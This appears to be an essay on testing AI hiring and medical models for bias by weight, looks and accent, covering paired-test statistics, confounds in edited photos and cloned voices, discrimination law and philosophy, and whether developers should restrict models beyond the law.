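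Suppose the net gap for race is 1 point, with an interval from about −2.1 to 4.1. Only the weight gap is significant, but the evidence that the model treats the two traits differently is weak, because the difference between the two gaps is 3 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 7.4.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, the researchers would need about 4,500 pairs of each of the four kinds. That would be very hard with human recruiters but is feasible with software. Gao and colleagues had each of their models judge more than 24,000 pairs.

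### Repeating the test

Testing one model with one prompt can't support a general conclusion. One way to repeat a test is to ask the identical question again, which shows how random the answers are. Hoffmann's model scored every combination of freelancer and project three times, and the score varied for only 2.48% of combinations. Researchers should average these repeats before calculating the interval, because they aren't new pairs.

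Changing the prompt or the analysis shows whether the result depends on an arbitrary choice. Keita and colleagues recalculated their salary gap in 48 different ways, and the gap remained every time. Anyone who tests three traits on five models also needs to correct for running 15 tests, or they may mistake a chance result for a real effect.

A finding of no bias means more when the test can detect small biases. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in their triage rankings. Their analysis measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it couldn't reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. Researchers who test for weight bias could switch a known share of the yes answers for fat applicants to no, then publish the smallest penalty their test can detect.

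### Weight in CVs and photographs

Hardly anyone states their weight in a CV, so a model that reads "I weigh 130 kilograms" in a job application might mark the applicant down for poor judgment about what to include, or detect that it is being tested. A placebo statement such as "I wear size 11 shoes" would measure part of that reaction. An indirect cue is more natural but adds other information. For example, running a hiking club for plus-size people also shows initiative, so the comparison applicant should run a hiking club too.

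It's easier to use a setting where people do record weight, such as medical notes. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models by varying the wording of such notes. To test for a model's own stigma, a researcher would instead vary only the recorded weight, in a case where weight shouldn't affect the decision, such as a cut hand.

Photographs are the natural way to signal weight in a hiring test, but a fat person and a thin person also differ in other ways. To reduce these differences for *Stigmatization of obese individuals by human resource professionals*, researchers photographed people aged 40 to 50 from the front in identical white T-shirts. *Are Dietitians With Obesity Perceived as Competent and Warm?*, a Brazilian study, used pictures of the same person before and after weight-loss surgery, partly because earlier attempts to change body size by computer had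 failed. However, the person is always older in the thin picture.

Image editors have improved since then, but they can still make unrequested changes. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) scored edited portraits for unintended changes in race, gender and skin tone. A weight test should also check for changes in apparent age. *Age Bias in Selection Decisions* found that an older-looking face hurt candidates' chances whatever their real age, so an editor that makes a face look ten years older as well as heavier would produce a penalty that isn't about weight.

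Signs of social class matter just as much. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) lists changes to a photograph that make a candidate more likely to be hired, including a business suit, an office background, a closer crop and a smile. If an edit that makes a person heavier also gives them a cheaper shirt, the test partly measures the model's response to class. People who don't know the purpose of the study could rate every edited picture for age, expression and apparent income, and the researchers could discard pairs whose ratings don't match.

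### Looks

Age complicates tests of attractiveness in the same way, since beauty filters make people look younger. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) offers part of a solution. The study changed only the faces in real photographs, not the clothes or background. It then used a model to label each expression as smiling, neutral or serious, and repeated an analysis using only pictures whose expression had stayed the same. A study of looks could likewise use only pictures in which apparent age had stayed the same.

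Weight and looks are harder to separate, as the Swedish field experiment showed. Researchers could match the fat and thin versions on attractiveness, but people may rate a face as less attractive because it is fat. Matching would then remove part of the stigma researchers want to measure. Reporting the gap with and without matching would be more informative than reporting only one.

### Accent

Accent is hard to test mainly because voices also differ in clarity, speed and recording quality. Wei and colleagues found that changing a voice's speed affected audio models' answers noticeably more than changing its volume. Researchers should therefore at least match the speed of the voices they compare.

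Voice cloning can produce the same words in any accent, but it may alter the accent. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, cloned 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. Listeners found the clones easier to understand than the original recordings, and the improvement was larger for the accented speakers. The accented clones also sounded less like the people they copied. The cloning programs may have weakened the accents, in which case a test that uses clones could miss a bias that real speakers would face.

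Real recordings avoid this but need many speakers. Lin and colleagues used two collections of recordings, and the models ranked similarly on both (rank correlation 0.76), which suggests that the test measured something about the models and not just about particular voices.

Another option is to have one person speak in both accents, as in the early matched guise tests, although the speaker may be less convincing in one of them. Whichever recordings they use, researchers should also have the model transcribe them, to check that it recognizes the words in both accents.

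## When treating people differently by weight, looks or accent is justified

A paired test can show that a model scores a fat applicant lower than a thin one, but not whether the lower score is unfair. Some differences in treatment are plainly fair. Doctors treating a blood clot with enoxaparin usually give 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, so a patient who weighs 120 kilograms needs twice the dose of one who weighs 60. This doesn't justify a model using weight to guess how hard somebody works.

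### When the trait matters to the task

Giving patients different doses of a drug because of their weight is justified when the right dose depends on weight. Casting actors by appearance is similar, because their appearance is part of the performance. An honesty score based on a face is a guess about character from appearance, so it needs evidence that honest and dishonest people have different faces. Agreement between human raters and a model about which faces look trustworthy isn't enough, because both can be wrong.

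Relevance alone doesn't determine what is fair, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives two counterexamples. An employer who chooses between applicants by flipping a coin uses something irrelevant to the job but doesn't discriminate. A restaurant owner who won't hire people of a certain race because racist customers would leave is discriminating, even though the reason is commercially relevant.

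In *The scourge of lookism*, the philosopher Andrew Mason uses the term "reaction qualifications" for traits that help someone do a job only because of how customers respond. For instance, viewers may prefer a good-looking newsreader partly because they assume good-looking people are trustworthy. Mason compares this with patients who trust male doctors more for sexist reasons. Being a man might then help a doctor treat them, but a hospital still shouldn't count it as a qualification.

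US courts take this position on sex. Dimapasoc (2024), in *Presuming Disparate Treatment*, cites a 1971 case in which an appeals court rejected the airline Pan Am's argument that it could favor women as flight attendants because passengers preferred them. Mason would extend the rule to appearance by disregarding customer reactions based on prejudice. Where prejudice against a feature is common, the employer would have to show that its customers' preference had another source.

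New Jersey's proposed weight law would make exceptions for safety and for jobs that really depend on size, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Could New Jersey Soon Offer Height and Weight Protections*. A roofing firm whose ladders hold 130 kilograms could probably use one of these exceptions, but a software company could not.

Machine learning makes it too easy to call a trait relevant. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter (2022) points out in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* that these systems look for correlations and may find one between, say, liking the colour green and repaying a loan. A hiring model trained on sales figures could likewise link thinness to higher sales when the cause is customers' prejudice. So a correlation is not enough to justify using weight or looks. The employer should also be able to explain what the trait has to do with the work.

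### When an accent interferes with the job

US employers may reject someone whose accent materially interferes with the job. The leading case, *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989), shows how easily an employer can meet that test. Manuel Fragante, from the Philippines, applied for a civil service job. His interviewers thought his heavy Filipino accent would be hard to understand over the telephone, and the city hired two people it considered better at speaking. The court ruled for the city, accepting that the job required good spoken English and that Fragante's accent got in the way.

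Mari Matsuda, a law professor who represented him, argued in *Voices of America* (1991) that courts defer too much to employers in such cases. Dimapasoc sets out the four questions she wanted courts to ask instead:

1. How much communication does the job require?
2. Did the employer assess the candidate's speech fairly?
3. Can the relevant listeners understand the candidate, leaving aside those who are prejudiced?
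4. What adjustments could the employer reasonably make?

On the second question, Matsuda suggested having the candidate make a real or simulated phone call instead of guessing how it would go. The third question matters for software that scores interviews, because the job usually involves speaking to people, not to a speech recogniser. If the recogniser garbles words that colleagues and customers would understand, the fault lies with the software.

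Listeners also adapt to accents. Dimapasoc cites a 2004 experiment in which native English speakers were slower to process Spanish- and Chinese-accented speech at first, but the gap shrank within a minute. A score based on a 20-second recording could therefore penalise speakers for a difficulty that would shrink during the first conversation.

Dimapasoc thinks Matsuda's fourth question would probably need new legislation, and that Matsuda's approach can miss employers who forgive other communication problems but not accents. In one case, a company turned down Derrick Roberts, a Jamaican applicant for a customer service job, because of his accent, but let nearly all other rejected applicants try again, including some who had spoken too softly. Dimapasoc proposes that courts presume discrimination when an employer makes allowances for one group but not for another that is equally hard to understand.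 Researchers could test a speech model in the same way by comparing its scores for mumbled and accented answers that listeners transcribe equally well.

Some people hear an accent when the speaker doesn't have one. Han, in *Assuming Accent*, describes an Alabama judge who put on a mock Asian accent after seeing a potential juror who looked Asian, although nothing suggests that the juror had spoken. A model that processes video could make a similar mistake, so a test should also pair the same voice with different faces.

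### Can people change their weight or accent?

Some people argue that weight and accent deserve less protection than race because people can change them. Courts sometimes reason this way about other traits. For example, the European Court of Human Rights treats immigration status as largely a choice and therefore finds unequal treatment based on it easier to justify (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*).

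One reply is that people have less control over their weight than this argument assumes. Mason quotes the philosopher Kate Manne's conclusion that genes probably account for at least 70% of the variation in body mass. But that figure describes differences across a population, not how much weight any one person could lose. New drugs also make weight easier to change. If protection depended on weight being fixed, it would weaken as the drugs improved, even for people who can't afford them or don't want to take them.

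The law doesn't consistently base protection on whether people can choose or change a trait. It protects religion, which people can change, and lets universities and music schools select for intelligence and musical talent, which people can't choose. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that many scholars prefer to ask whether a trait is irrelevant to the decision, or whether people who have it face prejudice and stigma.

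Matsuda argued that even if people can change their accents, nobody should have to alter a core part of their identity to take part in society. This argument works less well for weight, since many fat people don't see their size as part of who they are. For weight, it is enough that even if people choose to be heavy, the choice has no bearing on how well they do most jobs, such as accounting.

Choice still matters when the request is easy to meet and related to the work. A call centre can reasonably ask an employee to speak more slowly, but losing an accent altogether may take years and may not be possible. Han also warns that treating an accent as a personal failure excuses listeners from trying to understand.

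### Why it is wrong to score a fat applicant as less diligent

Suppose a hiring model scores two applications that differ only in their photographs, and gives the thin applicant 70 for diligence and the fat one 62. Does this count as discrimination, given that a model has no motives?

On one view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person discriminates when the victim's trait is among their reasons for acting. Another view requires only that the trait caused the worse treatment, so that the victim would have been treated better without it. The second view applies easily to software because a paired test measures this effect. Its difficulty, familiar to testers, is deciding what else to hold constant, such as how attractive the face is.

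Philosophers also disagree about what makes discrimination wrong. According to Wachter's summary, Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong because it demeans people and the person doing it has the power to put them down. The victim doesn't have to feel insulted. Laziness is a familiar slur against fat people, and an employer has power over applicants, so a report calling this woman less diligent would demean her by this standard. It is less clear that an eight-point deduction in a file nobody reads would do so.

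Eidelson (2015) holds that wrongful discrimination shows disrespect for someone as a person. Wachter reads him as saying that respecting people includes paying reasonable attention to what they have made of their lives. Diligence depends on what someone does, and an applicant's work history contains evidence of it. A model that lowers her score because of her body undervalues that evidence. Software can't have a disrespectful attitude, so the blame would have to fall on the people who built it or used it without checking.

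Even if weight slightly predicted diligence, it would be of little use to an employer choosing between applicants. Suppose, for illustration, that the two had a correlation of −0.1. If both followed a bell curve, the heavier of two people would be the less diligent one about 53% of the time (1/2 + arcsin(0.1)/π). That is barely better than tossing a coin, and most of the advantage might disappear once the employer had read the references. Some philosophers, including Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, defend statistical judgments when better information is too difficult or expensive to get, but here the employer already has each applicant's CV.

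Sophia Moreau thinks discrimination can be wrong because it places a group below others, denies people basic goods, or limits what she calls deliberative freedom, the freedom to make choices without being burdened by other people's assumptions about a trait. A fat applicant lacks this freedom whenever she has to consider her weight before deciding where to apply. Sangiovanni, in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, argues that deliberative freedom isn't a separate objection to discrimination. If that's right, Moreau's case here depends more on whether fat people are widely disadvantaged, and the evidence of this from hiring is only moderate.

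The diligence score is probably wrong on all three accounts, but they differ more on looks. Suppose the model gives handsome applicants extra points for intelligence. It is hard to explain what is wrong with this on Hellman's account, because nobody has insulted the plain applicants. Eidelson can explain it, because he thinks discrimination can be wrong whatever the trait, even someone's favourite colour. If there is only one vacancy, giving one applicant extra points also harms the others.

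### How long the list should be

Wachter argues that AI creates disadvantaged groups that the law doesn't recognise. Some are easy to describe, such as dog owners or video gamers, while others are defined by patterns of clicks or pixels that have no name. She cites reports that job applicants who used Chrome did better than those who used their computer's default browser, and that Dutch insurers charged more for flats with certain numbers, such as 4A.

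These groups don't fit the usual reasons for protection, because they have no history of oppression and may exist only briefly. Wachter would protect them because their members can't control, and often can't discover, what counts against them, which she calls artificial immutability. For example, a job applicant can't prepare for a model that measures her eye movements if she doesn't know about it, and knowing would help her little.

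Fat people, plain people and people with stigmatised accents have a more traditional claim to protection from discrimination than groups such as dog owners. Wachter reproduces a ten-question checklist by the legal scholar Iyiola Solanke, which includes whether a label has a long history, whether people use it to stereotype, and whether it blocks access to important resources. Obesity meets these criteria much better than dog ownership does. A developer could therefore test for weight bias without having to test for every possible trait.

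This partly answers the objection that a list going beyond the law would never end. But applying a checklist takes judgment, and people disagree about where the list should end. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius list obese people among the groups whose claim to protection is still debated. They also warn that a fully open list would leave companies unsure what they may do and let trivial complaints into court, such as one about small tax differences between cars.

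One proposal is for the law to list the main grounds of discrimination and end with a phrase such as "or any other ground". Judges would compare a new trait with the listed ones, and a company that used the trait would have to give a reasonable justification. A developer could do something similar by testing a fixed set of traits before every release and investigating others when complaints or unexplained patterns appear.

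A ban on discrimination by looks would also be harder to enforce, because few people want to go to court to prove that others find them ugly. Mason raises this problem but still favours legislation, and Mason and Minerva (2020) argue for adding appearance to Britain's Equality Act. Enforcement is easier with software, because an auditor can run thousands of photographs through a model without anyone having to come forward.

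### May a developer go beyond the law?

Even if it is wrong for a model to penalize people for their weight, looks or accent, it may not be the developer's job to remove the penalty. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that judges who add protected grounds lack the democratic legitimacy of a legislature, and a software company has even less. Wachter reports that many scholars think private employers may use arbitrary criteria, such as star signs, unless this infringes some other right. But a developer is also a private business, so it has the same freedom to decide what kind of hiring model to sell.

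Scale makes arbitrary decisions more serious. Wachter cites Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that one arbitrary decision may not matter morally, but that excluding someone everywhere needs justification. Suppose ten employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If all ten use one model that always gives her the same result, the chance is 30%.

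Developers also have reason to be cautious about stricter rules, because each rule would affect every employer that used the model. It therefore matters whether the employer asked the model to penalize people for their weight, looks or accent. An employer who buys a screening tool hasn't usually told it to assume that fat people are lazy. Removing that assumption corrects a fault in the product, just as stopping the model from misreading dates would, and doesn't override anyone's decision. The developer therefore doesn't need a mandate from voters to do it.

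A bar in Newark that asks an AI system to pick slim waiting staff is a harder case. The request may be legal there, and a developer that refuses it is imposing its own policy. The developer can still refuse, as other businesses refuse work they find objectionable, but this is harder to justify if employers have no other supplier. As a compromise, the developer could require the bar to state the rule openly and apply it itself, so that applicants and legislators could hold a person to account for the decision.

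A developer's rule that goes beyond the law could also do harm if it is too crude. Someone with arthritis in the knees who asks what might help should hear that losing weight often eases the pain. A model trained to avoid anything unflattering about weight might leave this out. It would be just as bad for a model to focus on weight when someone has hurt her knee in a fall, because she may have a fracture and needs an examination more than advice about her diet.

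A sensible rule would let weight affect medical advice where the evidence supports it, but never an estimate of someone's character. A model could then tell a patient with arthritis that losing weight may help, without suggesting that she lacks willpower. Developers would need to test the model on questions where weight matters as well as questions where it doesn't, because a model that never mentioned weight could pass a test containing only the second kind.
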